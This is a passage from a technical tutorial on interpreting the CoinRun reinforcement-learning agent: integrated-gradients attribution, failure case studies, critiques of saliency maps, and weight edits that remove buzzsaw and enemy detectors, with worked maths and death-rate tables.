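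Keeping the residual preserves completeness. Adding up all entries of *T* for one frame, with *p* for the position, *c* for the component and *j* for the channel, gives

$$V(x)-F(0)=\sum_{p,c}\big(W^{+}_{pc}-W^{-}_{pc}\big)\sum_j H_{cj}\;+\;\sum_{p,j}R_{pj}$$

when the integral is exact. Hilton and colleagues display the residual as an additional feature alongside the components. A large residual warns that the labelled components leave out much of what determined the value, and this happens in some unusual frames. A residual that sums to zero can also hide large positive and negative entries that cancel, so its total absolute size is a better measure of what is missing.

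### Attribution to an action

The same calculation works for any single number the network computes. The number to use for the value is obvious, but an action has several candidates, and they can give opposite answers.

The network's score for action *k* is called a logit, *z<sub>k</sub>*, and the action's probability is

$$\pi_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A component could have a large attribution to the logit of jumping without making the agent any more likely to jump, because adding the same amount to all nine logits leaves every probability unchanged. Attributing the log-probability, log π<sub>*k*</sub>, instead takes the competing actions into account. The difference between two logits, *z<sub>k</sub>* − *z<sub>j</sub>*, equals log(π<sub>*k*</sub>/π<sub>*j*</sub>) and measures the preference for one action over another.

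Suppose an agent has three actions and its logits depend only on a buzzsaw component with strength *b*. The logit is 2*b* for jumping, 3*b* for moving right, and 0 for moving left. At the baseline, where *b* = 0, all three actions are equally likely. At *b* = 1, the probability of jumping is *e*<sup>2</sup>/(*e*<sup>2</sup> + *e*<sup>3</sup> + 1), or about 26%. Because only this component has any effect, completeness assigns it the whole change in each logit and each probability.

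| Quantity attributed | Attribution to the buzzsaw component |
|---|---|
| Logit of jumping | +2.00 |
| Log-probability of jumping | −0.25 |
| Jumping compared with moving right | −1.00 |
| Jumping compared with moving left | +2.00 |

The component raises the logit of jumping but makes jumping less likely, because it raises the logit of moving right even more. To find out why the agent jumped instead of running into a buzzsaw, a researcher would look at the difference between the two actions' logits. The log-probability is better for explaining why an action was likely overall.

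Differences are also convenient to compute. Integrated gradients is linear, so the attribution to *z<sub>k</sub>* − *z<sub>j</sub>* is the attribution to *z<sub>k</sub>* minus the attribution to *z<sub>j</sub>*. A program that has processed all nine logits can compare any pair without further work. This shortcut does not extend to the log-probability, whose gradient is

$$\nabla\log\pi_k=\nabla z_k-\sum_j\pi_j\nabla z_j$$

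The probabilities on the right change along the path, so the program has to combine the gradients at each step before averaging them.

Published examples attribute different quantities. For an image classifier, Sundararajan and colleagues attribute a class score between 0 and 1. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) gives the log-probability of a class as its example. Hilton and colleagues write that their method works for any of the network's outputs, but they give details only for the value and don't specify which quantity they would use for an action. Since the network's policy outputs are logits, the most literal reading is that they would attribute logits. Anyone who uses the study's separately released code (OpenAI, 2020) to explain actions should check which quantity it differentiates.

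In CoinRun, three of the nine actions do nothing, so the probability that the agent stands still is split among them. A researcher studying why the agent stands still should add up these probabilities before applying attribution. The agent also picks each action at random according to its probability, so attribution can explain why jumping had a probability of 5%, but not why the agent jumped on that occasion.

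### The choice of path

The straight line is only one possible path from zero to the actual activations. In the earlier example, raising *a*<sub>1</sub> to its full value before *a*<sub>2</sub> attributes 2 to each activation, while raising *a*<sub>2</sub> first attributes 4 to *a*<sub>1</sub> and 0 to *a*<sub>2</sub>. In both cases the attributions sum to 4 and the term 2*a*<sub>1</sub> counts towards *a*<sub>1</sub>, so the path only affects how the contribution of the product is split between the two activations.

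Sundararajan and colleagues defend their choice with axioms, which are properties that any attribution method should have, including completeness. Attributions should also depend only on the function, not on how the network implements it. An input that never affects the output should get zero attribution. Attribution should be linear, so that the attributions for a weighted sum of functions are the same weighted sum of their attributions. Path methods have all these properties, and among methods that use a single path, only the straight line always gives equal credit to two inputs with equal values and interchangeable roles.

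*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) points out, however, that averages over several paths can satisfy the same axioms and still treat interchangeable inputs equally. The Shapley–Shubik method raises the inputs one at a time and averages over every possible order. For the function min(*a*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub>) at (1, 3), it gives each input ½. Integrated gradients gives *a*<sub>1</sub> the full 1, because *a*<sub>1</sub> is the smaller input all along the straight line. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss this case and call the preference between the two results somewhat subjective.

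Later work repaired the argument for uniqueness by changing the axioms. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that other researchers had found counterexamples to the original claims. They then prove that integrated gradients is the only method satisfying certain other sets of axioms. One set adds symmetric monotonicity to completeness, linearity and zero credit for irrelevant inputs. Someone who rejects the added requirements could still choose a different method.

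*Interpretability*, a post by the AI safety organization Apollo Research, proposes an axiom specifically for hidden layers. A layer's activations form a vector, which can be described with any set of perpendicular axes. If one axis points along the activation vector, the other coordinates are zero, and the axiom requires that they get no credit. A path that leaves the straight line makes some of those coordinates nonzero on the way and can give them credit, so only the straight line always satisfies the axiom.

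This argument is strongest when no set of axes is special. In layer 2b, the channel axes seem special, because the ReLUs act on each channel separately and the components were close to single channels. That weakens the case for treating all axes alike, though the straight line is still a simple choice that treats the channels equally.

### The choice of baseline

The baseline affects the answer as much as the path does. Suppose the activations in the earlier example are usually (1, 1), and a researcher uses those values as the baseline instead of zero. *F*(1, 1) is 3 and *F*(1, 2) is 4, so only 1 point is left to divide. All of it goes to *a*<sub>2</sub>, and *a*<sub>1</sub>, which had 3 of the 4 points before, gets nothing because it equals its baseline value. A typical baseline therefore measures the contribution of whatever is unusual about the current frame, rather than of everything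 present, as the zero baseline does.

With a zero baseline, an activation of zero always has zero attribution, because the formula multiplies by the activation. The absence of a coin therefore can't give a coin channel negative attribution. With an average baseline it could, if the channel is usually slightly active and its activity raises the value.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that represents a complete absence of signal and has an output near zero, such as a black image for an image classifier. The attributions then add up to roughly the output itself. In CoinRun, the output at the baseline, *F*(0), is not near zero. Hilton and colleagues report that it is of the same order as the average value, so the attributions explain only how far a frame's value lies above or below *F*(0). This makes it convenient to read them as good and bad news. But zero activations throughout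 layer 2b do not correspond to an empty level, and may not correspond to any possible game frame.

Apollo Research also considers using the average activation as the baseline and says it has no principled way to choose between baselines. One commenter on the post objected to the method more broadly, arguing that derivatives near the baseline shouldn't matter and that completeness isn't worth having. Another replied that the numbers would hardly count as attributions without a constraint like this on their total.

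### What an attribution can establish

Completeness can make attributions worse at predicting what happens when a component is removed. In the example, setting *a*<sub>1</sub> to zero lowers *F* from 4 to 0, and setting *a*<sub>2</sub> to zero lowers it from 4 to 2. These drops of 4 and 2 are exactly what gradient times activation gave. Integrated gradients gives 3 and 1 because its attributions have to sum to 4, so a researcher who used the 3 to predict the effect of removing *a*<sub>1</sub> would underestimate it.

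*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit on what complete and linear methods can establish. These methods include integrated gradients and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values. The limit concerns using attributions alone to infer how a small change in one feature would affect the output, such as whether the output would rise or fall.

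Two networks with one activation each illustrate the difficulty. In the first, the value rises steadily by 0.1 as the activation goes from 0 to 1. In the second, the value rises by 0.3 until the activation reaches 0.5, then falls, ending 0.1 above its starting point. At an activation of 1, completeness gives both the same attribution, +0.1. But increasing the activation slightly would raise the value in the first network and lower it in the second, so a positive attribution does not imply that a larger activation would raise the value.

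The theorem treats the question as a statistical test between two hypotheses about the network, for example that the output rises with the feature and that it falls. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, each in the worst case over all networks that fit. For any test that uses only the attributions,

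$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin achieves ½ + ½ = 1, so no such test is guaranteed to do better than guessing. The proof shows that some network can combine any behaviour near the current input with any attribution, because its behaviour between the baseline and the neighbourhood of the input can vary freely. This requires a baseline outside that neighbourhood and a class of networks that can represent simple piecewise linear functions, as ordinary ReLU networks can.

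A worst case over all possible networks may not apply to a particular trained network, and Bilodeau and colleagues address this in two ways. They show that for a family of very simple functions, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the slope more than a quarter of the time on average. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image, and tested how well attributions predicted the response to changing one feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

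Those image experiments treated single pixels as features and varied them by 10% of their range, with similar results for variations from 1% to 50%. Removing a component in layer 2b is a different kind of change to a very different kind of feature. The experiments are a good reason to distrust predictions about small changes, but they don't show how well attribution identifies the components whose removal would matter to the CoinRun agent.

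Grouping features may help in some cases. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attribution to individual features fails even for some simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and gives a positive result for attribution to groups. But its groups are part of networks designed to produce their own attributions, so the result may not apply to components that NMF finds in an existing agent.

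Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then evaluating the network directly. They prove that if the output cannot change faster than *L* times the change in the feature, *n* random evaluations detect an effect of at least ε within a range δ with probability

$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^{n}$$

and never report an effect where there is none. With *L* = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five evaluations give a probability of 92% for one feature. For ten features that may interact, they estimate that about 20,000 evaluations are needed to exceed 90%.

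Integrated gradients is still useful for narrowing the search. Ten gradient calculations give an attribution for all 32,768 activations in a frame, whereas removing the activations one at a time would take 32,768 evaluations. With only four components, evaluating *F* with every combination of them present or removed takes 16 evaluations, and would also show when one component can make up for the removal of another.

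## Observation: reading the agent's successes, failures and errors

Attribution explains one frame at a time, but the step that makes the agent lose a level may come well before its death. Hilton and colleagues therefore built an interactive display of attributions over whole episodes. They used it to study how the agent loses levels and when its value estimate is wrong.

### A whole episode on one screen

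The display plays an episode like a video, with positive and negative attributions in separate panels. Each component has its own colour, and a legend shows the dataset examples its label is based on. Pointing at a legend entry isolates that component. A timeline of compressed frames lets the viewer jump to any step. The viewer can also see the network's value estimate and action probabilities at each step, along with the action that the program sampled.

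Raw attributions are hard to see because they are concentrated. In the frame where ten combinations of position and component account for more than 80% of the total, an accurate overlay would show a few intense dots. The full version of the display spreads each attribution over neighbouring positions, so the size of a coloured patch indicates the attribution's strength. This makes strengths easier to compare but blurs the attributions' exact locations.

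In a typical episode, obstacles, coins and enemies all contribute visibly to the value estimate, but a feature can affect this estimate without affecting the choice of action. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma et al., 2019) gives the example of a chess position in which White's best move is a bishop move that traps two black pieces. Removing White's queen greatly changes the value of the position, so earlier methods highlight the queen, although it has no role in the trap. Similarly, a coin in CoinRun may raise the value whatever the agent does next.

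Their remedy is to convert the expected returns of all moves into shares that sum to 1, and to measure how far the share of the chosen move falls when a piece is removed. They call this drop Δ*p*. A second quantity, *K*, is close to 1 if the removal leaves the balance among the other moves unchanged, and approaches 0 if it changes that balance drastically. The importance of the piece is the harmonic mean of the two:

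$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

Hilton and colleagues' published episodes use value attribution, which can show whether the network detected a buzzsaw. To find out why the agent kept moving right, a viewer also has to look at the action probabilities.

### Three lost levels

Hilton and colleagues report that the trained agent fails about one level in 200, but in their separate test on 10,000 levels it failed 0.73%. Buzzsaws caused about half of the failures in that test. They examined a few failures step by step, could usually explain them, and chose three to publish.

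In one failure, the agent is in mid-air when a moving enemy passes in front of a buzzsaw and hides it. The agent keeps moving right. By the time the buzzsaw reappears, the agent has gone too far to avoid it, since pressing left or right has less effect in the air than on the ground.

In another failure, the agent stands on a box with an enemy below. The agent presses down, which Hilton and colleagues interpret as an attempt to delay a jump. But down also makes the character step off a box, so the agent drops onto the enemy.

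In the remaining case, the agent jumps towards a platform. The picture is centred on the character, so a high jump can move the platform off the bottom of the picture. When this happens, the agent stops short and misses the landing.

Hilton and colleagues attribute many failures to the network's lack of memory. This fits the buzzsaw and platform failures well, because both objects were visible earlier and an agent that remembered their positions could have steered accordingly. It fits the box failure less well. The game draws the character differently when it is about to jump, so a single frame may have contained everything the agent needed, and pressing down may have been a poor choice.

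It may also have been an unlucky draw. Hilton and colleagues say that the random sampling of actions is commonly part of the reason for a failure, though they do not divide the blame in each case. Even very rare bad draws could matter at this failure rate. Suppose that a level contains five moments at which a wrong action is fatal, and that the policy gives the wrong action a probability of only 0.1% each time. The agent then fails with probability

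$$1-0.999^5 \approx 0.5\%$$

or one level in 200, without any error in what it detects.

Replaying a level from shortly before the death would help to separate the two causes. If the agent usually survives when the program draws new actions, the original draw was unlucky, but if it usually dies, the policy is at fault. To test whether the agent died because the enemy hid the buzzsaw, one could redraw the same frames with the buzzsaw in front of the enemy. The probability of moving right should then fall as soon as the buzzsaw is visible. If it doesn't, the blocked view does not explain the death.

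### Searching for surprises

Deaths are easy to find in a recording, but errors that do no harm are not. To find these, Hilton and colleagues reused the advantage calculation from PPO training, called generalized advantage estimation (GAE):

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

They kept the training settings, including λ = 0.95, so the weight of a later error δ halves about every 13 steps. An unusually high or low result means that either something unexpected happened or the network's estimate was wrong.

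The search turned up a couple of cases in which the value changed sharply for a single frame because the network responded to an object that was not there. Hilton and colleagues call these hallucinations. In one, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background happened to appear next to a wall, and the value rose from 95% to 98% because the network treated the shape as a coin. In the other, the value fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the grey-blue agent crouching against a mottled background for a buzzsaw. The frame also contained a real buzzsaw, but most of the effect came from the agent's position.

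Such errors have a recognizable pattern. The table ignores the slight discount and assumes that the value returns to its earlier level after one frame and stays there.

| False detection | Value before, during and after | GAE one frame earlier | GAE at the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 0.95, 0.98, 0.95 | +0.0015 | −0.03 |
| Buzzsaw | 0.94, 0.85, 0.94 | −0.0045 | +0.09 |

One frame before the false coin, the rise of 0.03 almost cancels the fall that follows, which is weighted by 0.95. In the frame with the false coin, only the fall remains, so the agent's action there appears to have turned out badly. The false buzzsaw has the opposite effect, because its disappearance looks like a success.

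GAE compares the network's estimates with its own later estimates, so this search favours brief errors. If the network overestimated the agent's chances by 5 points throughout an episode, the error would produce no jump, and detecting it would require comparing the estimates with the outcomes of many episodes. Hilton and colleagues note that the two errors were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour, but we would expect this search to find mostly brief errors. The value estimate also has no role in choosing actions after training, so a false detection can cause a bad move only if it also affects the policy through the shared layers.

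Attribution is particularly useful for locating the source of such a jump. The baseline *F*(0) is the same for every frame, so completeness implies that the change in value between two frames *x* and *x*′ equals the total change in the attributions:

$$V(x')-V(x)=\sum_i\big[\mathrm{attr}_i(x')-\mathrm{attr}_i(x)\big]$$

For the false coin, the attributions must add up to the rise of 3 points, apart from the error of the ten-step approximation. If nearly all of that total falls on the yellow-brown shape, the shape is probably the cause. Painting over it and running the network again would test this directly. One edited frame would be enough, because the network has no memory.

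### Odd signs and outliers

Most value attributions have the expected sign, positive for coins and negative for enemies. But in the frame with the concentrated attributions, the buzzsaw component has positive attribution at one position and negative attribution at the position next to it, which, taken literally, means that part of a buzzsaw raises the agent's value estimate.

The researchers' best guess is collinearity. When two features nearly always occur together, training determines their combined effect but not how the network divides it between them. In their example, a value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level, with its coin and long wall, comes into view. The network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall.

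| In the picture | Coin +1, wall +1 | Coin +3, wall −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Coin and long wall | +2 | +2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Coin only | +1 | +3 |
| Long wall only | +1 | −1 |

If training contains only the cases in the top two rows, nothing in it favours either solution. A simple linear model shows how the odd one could arise. Let *w<sub>c</sub>* and *w<sub>w</sub>* be the weights of the coin and the wall, both with activation 1 at the end of a level. The squared error is

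$$(w_c+w_w-2)^2$$

Its derivative is the same for both weights, so each training step changes them by the same amount and preserves the difference between them. Training that starts from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), while training that starts from (2.5, −1.5) ends at (3, −1). The final weights depend on the random starting weights, so two equally good agents could give the wall opposite signs.

In the second solution, a negative attribution to the wall accurately describes the network, which subtracts a point for the wall. This does not mean that the network predicts failure whenever it detects a wall, because the coin adds more than the wall subtracts. For neighbouring positions on one buzzsaw, summing the attributions over the whole object should be more reliable than reading each position separately. To separate coins from walls, researchers need levels in which they occur apart. Langosco, Koch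 and colleagues (2021) produced such levels by moving the coin, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) measured such a correlation in Pong, the Atari table-tennis game. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle were 99.6% correlated over 100,000 frames of random play. Heatmaps of trained agents highlight the ball and both paddles. An agent could produce a map like this by watching the ball and aiming past the opponent, or by using the opponent's paddle to locate the ball.

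Attributions are strangest in frames where the network's output is extreme. In the frame with the false buzzsaw, most components have substantial positive and negative attributions at once. A large part of the attribution in such frames often falls into the residual as well. Hilton and colleagues have no good explanation for the mixed signs, but suggest that features may interact in more complicated ways than usual. To explain the residual, they point out that the factorization gives every frame equal weight, so a few outliers hardly affect the components. A rare event that lasts one frame may not even be in the sample of a few thousand frames. The components therefore tend to fit worst in the frames a researcher most wants to explain, where the network makes unusual errors.

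### From a story to a test

Hilton and colleagues describe their examples as cherry-picked, and they devised each explanation after seeing the outcome. They do not say how many failures they examined or how many they could not explain. The examples show that the display can suggest detailed and plausible causes, but not how often those causes are correct. Explanations that mention intentions are especially hard to check, because the recording shows that the agent pressed down but not whether it did so to delay a jump.

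Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found the same weakness throughout the literature on saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. From a set of 90 papers, they collected 46 claims about agents that relied on such maps. The claims came from 11 of the papers. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned. Only three came with additional or more direct experimental evidence, and for one of these the evidence was more saliency maps from further runs.

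They then tested three explanations on agents for Breakout and Amidar, using versions of the games in which they could set the state directly. Changing the state and rendering a new frame avoids the unnatural images that blurring or masking pixels produces. They restated each explanation as a prediction that if objects are salient because the agent has learned a concept, those objects should remain salient when the game changes in ways that preserve the concept. They used several kinds of saliency map in all three tests.

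In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Agents are often said to learn to dig a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it. The tunnel is bright on saliency maps, but this is poor evidence that agents have a general concept of a tunnel, because the saliency depended heavily on location when Atrey and colleagues moved the whole pattern of bricks sideways. An agent that aims at tunnels should respond to the tunnel in its new position, but the saliency weakened when they moved the bricks left and strengthened when they moved them right. Moving the ball and paddle too did not restore the original pattern.

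In Amidar, the player fills in a maze while avoiding enemies, and saliency maps often highlight the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways: occasionally resetting it to zero, replacing it with random numbers, holding it constant, and making it count down. All four changes affected the agent's rewards, often because it died early, but saliency on the score followed nearly the same pattern over time as before. Correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and only one was statistically significant. The maps correctly indicated that the score mattered to the agent, but they gave almost no information about how it affected the agent's behavior.

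The last test examined the impression that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the relationship was weak and inconsistent across the five enemies. One showed a modest correlation in the expected direction (−0.275), but this shrank to −0.028 when the researchers moved that enemy. None of the five showed a clear effect of distance. The recorded frames alone were enough to cast doubt on an explanation that had seemed obvious to viewers.

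These maps attribute an agent's outputs to pixels, while Hilton and colleagues attribute the value to labelled components of a hidden layer, which leaves the viewer less to interpret. The CoinRun attributions also add up to a known total. But neither property prevents a viewer from inventing a purpose for an action or mistaking one of two correlated objects for the cause. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but not for confirming them, and the same caution applies to the CoinRun case studies.

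Testing whether people find explanations helpful would not settle whether those explanations reflect how an agent makes its decisions. Puri and colleagues gave 40 chess players 15 puzzles, some with saliency maps for the correct move. Players solved 57% of the puzzles without a map, 72% with maps from the new method, and only 41% and 25% with maps from two older methods. The paper's text nevertheless describes the worst-scoring maps as marginally better than none. Bad maps can evidently mislead people. But a map that highlights the pieces involved in the solution also gives players a hint, so good scores do not prove that it reflects how the chess program chose its move.

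### Newer tests of attributions

More recent work has used attributions to make predictions about behaviour. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) added up the saliency of all pixels belonging to each object and averaged the totals over many frames. In Breakout, the bricks received about 60% of the saliency in agents trained with DQN or QR-DQN, but only about 20% in agents trained with A2C or PPO. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while the other agents played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the score and the wall above the bricks, which affected a similar number of pixels, did not measurably harm any of the agents.

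The researchers also trained agents on versions of Pong with two balls and different rewards for hitting them. They tested 20 agents from each version on 100 choices each, where an agent could reach either ball but not both. The agents mostly chose the ball with the higher saliency, and swapping the balls' colours did not change this preference. Three other saliency methods reproduced the main differences in saliency.

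This is better evidence than an explanation of a few frames, because the agents' behaviour could have contradicted the maps. But it concerns averages over groups of agents. The algorithms differ in many ways, and one of those differences could make an agent both sensitive to colour and more responsive to bricks. The result also doesn't establish why an agent made a particular move, which the CoinRun failure analyses try to explain.

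*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) takes the stricter view that maps can identify the decisive parts of a picture, but only changing the game can expose an agent's reliance on shortcuts. Its test suite modifies Atari games, mostly through simplifications such as recolouring or hiding objects. The Breakout result supports the case for such tests, but also suggests that attributions can help researchers decide which changes to try.

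Some effects appear only over a whole episode. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) ranks the inputs of robot-control networks by importance, replaces the highest-ranked ones, and runs the task again from the same starting state. If the ranking is good, the replacements should cause many failures. Rankings based on the outcomes of whole runs scored 0.810 on this test, compared with 0.670 for rankings based on the robot's immediate action. Keeping only the highest-ranked inputs restored little of the robots' success under any method, so it was easier to find inputs that a task depends on than a small set that is enough to complete it. The procedure would also suit CoinRun, where a researcher could restart a lost level with one object changed.

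Even a successful test of this kind checks only the consequences of an explanation, since nobody knows the true mechanism inside a trained agent. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) addresses this problem by rebuilding the Atari console as a program through which gradients can flow. Both versions of the program exactly reproduce a reference emulator's memory and screen on all 64 supported games. Researchers can therefore compare an attribution with the console's known workings, as the paper demonstrates for the path from the joystick to the screen. However, only the console's mechanism is known, so a neural network that plays on it is still just as hard to verify.

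## Intervention: editing the weights to blind the agent

The case studies suggest that the agent avoids buzzsaws because a component in layer 2b detects them. If so, an agent without this component should run into buzzsaws and otherwise play as before. Hilton and colleagues tested this prediction for two components, one that detects buzzsaws and one that detects enemies moving left. They edited the weights to remove each component, then had the edited agent play 10,000 levels without retraining.

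The test matters because networks can carry information that they do not use. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) found examples in BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. In *Amnesic Probing*, they trained simple classifiers to read grammatical properties from BERT's activations, then removed each property and measured how well the model still predicted words. One classifier could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Removing this information did not reduce the model's accuracy (94.0% before, 94.2% after). Removing fine-grained parts of speech, which a classifier could read with 90% accuracy, cut the model's accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. Across six properties, how easily a classifier could read a property was almost uncorrelated with how much its removal affected the model's predictions.

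Observation is still a sensible first step. A space of 32 channels has infinitely many directions, and attribution narrows them down to a few worth testing. It also provides a specific prediction that the test could disprove. If a direction detects buzzsaws, removing it should increase deaths from buzzsaws in particular, which would be more informative than seeing the agent play worse after removing an arbitrary direction.

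### Projecting out a component

A component is a direction *v* in channel space, given by 32 non-negative weights. For the edits, Hilton and colleagues used components from the factorization of value attributions. To remove one, they built the matrix *P*, which acts on the activations *a* at a single position as follows:

$$P = I - \frac{vv^{\top}}{\lVert v\rVert^2}, \qquad Pa = a - \frac{v\cdot a}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v$$

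Here *I* is the identity matrix. The fraction on the right measures how much of *v* the activations contain, and the projection subtracts that amount. With three channels and *v* = (0, 3, 4), the squared length of *v* is 25, and

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0.64&-0.48\\0&-0.48&0.36\end{pmatrix},\qquad P\begin{pmatrix}5\\3\\4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}5\\0\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad P\begin{pmatrix}5\\4\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}5\\2.56\\-1.92\end{pmatrix}$$

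The vector (5, 3, 4) is *v* plus activity in an unrelated channel, so the projection removes *v* and leaves the rest unchanged. In (5, 4, 0), the second channel is active without the third, perhaps because of some other object. The projection still subtracts 12/25 = 0.48 of *v*, or (0, 1.44, 1.92), which makes the third channel negative.

ReLUs and L2 pooling never output negative values, so no game frame could have produced that negative number, and the next layer never received one during training. This problem affects any component spread over several channels. The projected vector is perpendicular to *v*, so its entries, weighted by *v*, sum to zero. Since the weights are non-negative, the entries in the component's channels must either all be zero or include a negative one.

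The projection also affects other components that share a channel with *v*. In the earlier factorization example, the coin pattern was (1, 0, 2) and the wall pattern was (0, 3, 1). Projecting out the coin pattern changes the activation of a wall with no coin nearby to (−0.4, 3, 0.2), reducing its activity in the shared channel by 80%.

The researchers built the projection into the weights of layer 3a, the next convolutional layer. Its filters cover 5 by 5 positions, and at each of these 25 positions a 32 × 32 matrix *K* connects the incoming channels to the outgoing ones. They replaced every *K* with *PK*. Because *P* is symmetric,

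$$a^{\top}(PK) = (Pa)^{\top}K$$

so the edited layer computes exactly what the original layer would have computed from projected activations. The layers up to 2b remain unchanged. The value function and the policy both depend on layer 3a, so both lose the component.

### Almost the same as deleting a channel

The components that Hilton and colleagues found were close to one-hot, which removes most of these complications. If all the weight of *v* falls on one channel, *P* sets that channel to zero and leaves the others unchanged, so it creates no negative values. The edit then amounts to deleting the weights that connect that channel to layer 3a.

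When *v* has only small weights on other channels, projecting it out is similar to deleting its main channel. For *v* = (0.1, 1, 0), the projection turns (5, 4, 2) into about (4.55, −0.46, 2), whereas deleting the second channel would give (5, 0, 2).

Layer 3a receives layer 2b's activations only after L2 pooling. The edit therefore projects the pooled activations, although the researchers computed *v* from the activations before pooling. For a one-hot component, deleting the channel before or after pooling gives the same result, because pooling treats each channel separately.

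For a mixed component, the order of pooling and projection matters. Suppose that *v* = (3, 4) in two channels, and that the four activations in a block are (3, 4), (4, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 0). Taking the root of the summed squares in each channel gives (5, 4), and then projecting out *v* gives (1.28, −0.96). Projecting first would turn the second activation into (2.56, −1.92) and the others into zero. Pooling would then remove the minus sign by squaring, giving (2.56, 1.92), which still contains a good deal of *v*. Editing the weights that follow the pooling step ensures that no part of *v* reaches layer 3a.

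A one-hot edit leaves the network's value and action probabilities exactly unchanged in any frame where the deleted channel is zero everywhere. Side effects can therefore only begin in frames where the channel is active. If the channel is active only for buzzsaws, the agent's behaviour cannot change until one appears.

### Deaths by cause

The table gives the percentage of levels that each agent failed, by the object that killed it. Each agent played 10,000 levels, so 0.01% is one level. The standard errors are √(*p*(1 − *p*)/10,000), where *p* is the proportion of levels failed.

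| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 ± 0.06 | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.12 ± 0.03 | 0.08 ± 0.03 | 0.73 ± 0.09 |
| Buzzsaw edit | 12.76 ± 0.33 | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.08 ± 0.03 | 0.05 ± 0.02 | 13.05 ± 0.34 |
| Left-moving enemy edit | 0.36 ± 0.06 | 4.69 ± 0.21 | 0.97 ± 0.10 | 0.07 ± 0.03 | 6.09 ± 0.24 |

Both edits had the predicted effect. Removing the buzzsaw component made deaths from buzzsaws about 34 times as common, and removing the component for left-moving enemies made deaths from those enemies about 29 times as common. Both increases are far too large to be due to chance.

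Hilton and colleagues give the original agent's failure rate as one in 200. At that rate, it would fail about 50 of 10,000 levels, give or take 7, but it failed 73 in the test. The one-in-200 figure is probably just rounded loosely. The difference doesn't matter for judging the edits, whose effects are many times larger.

### Side effects

Hilton and colleagues conclude that the edits had no statistically measurable effects on the agent's other abilities. The figures for the buzzsaw edit support this. The number of levels in which the agent died to left-moving enemies stayed at 16, and deaths in the other two categories each fell by less than one standard error of the difference.

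For the other edit, the claim depends on what counts as another ability. Deaths on right-moving enemies rose from 12 levels to 97. The increase is 0.85 percentage points, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{0.035^2 + 0.098^2} \approx 0.10$$

or about eight standard errors. It is clearly measurable, and it makes up 16% of the total increase in deaths on enemies.

The researchers point out that moving enemies can change direction. An agent might ignore an enemy coming towards it, get too close, and die just after the enemy turns round. The game would then record the death under right-moving enemies, even though the agent had failed to respond to a left-moving one. This explanation is reasonable, but the death counts alone cannot confirm it. The deleted channel might also help the network detect enemies moving right. For example, all the enemy sprites have white trails, and a channel that responds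 partly to the trail could help detect enemies moving in either direction.

If the game's records showed that most of the 85 additional deaths involved an enemy that had turned in the previous few steps, the researchers' explanation would be right. One could also run the edited agent in levels where enemies only move right. Deaths should then be about as rare as for the original agent, unless the edit also damaged the detection of right-moving enemies. Until someone runs one of these tests, it is safer to say that the edit impaired the agent's handling of enemies without affecting its handling of buzzsaws.

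Even the figures that did not change rule out only fairly large effects. With 16 deaths on left-moving enemies both before and after the buzzsaw edit, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.11 to +0.11 percentage points. The true death rate could have risen by more than half without the test detecting it, because the original agent dies so rarely that there are few deaths to compare.

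Deaths are also a crude measure of behaviour. An edited agent might hesitate, jump unnecessarily or take longer to reach the coin, and still complete the level. A more sensitive test would run both networks on the same frames and compare their action probabilities. Elazar and colleagues made this kind of comparison for predicted words, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the original policy π and the edited policy π′, it is

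$$D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi') = \sum_k \pi_k\log\frac{\pi_k}{\pi'_k}$$

This is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. In frames without buzzsaws, a well-targeted buzzsaw edit should keep it close to zero.

### How blind is the edited agent?

An agent that fails 12.76% of levels on buzzsaws still avoids most of them. To find out how an agent does when it can't see buzzsaws at all, Hilton and colleagues made the buzzsaws invisible and had the original agent play another 10,000 levels. It died on buzzsaws in 32.20% of them. It completed most of the others, presumably because many levels have few buzzsaws and it clears some of them while jumping for other reasons.

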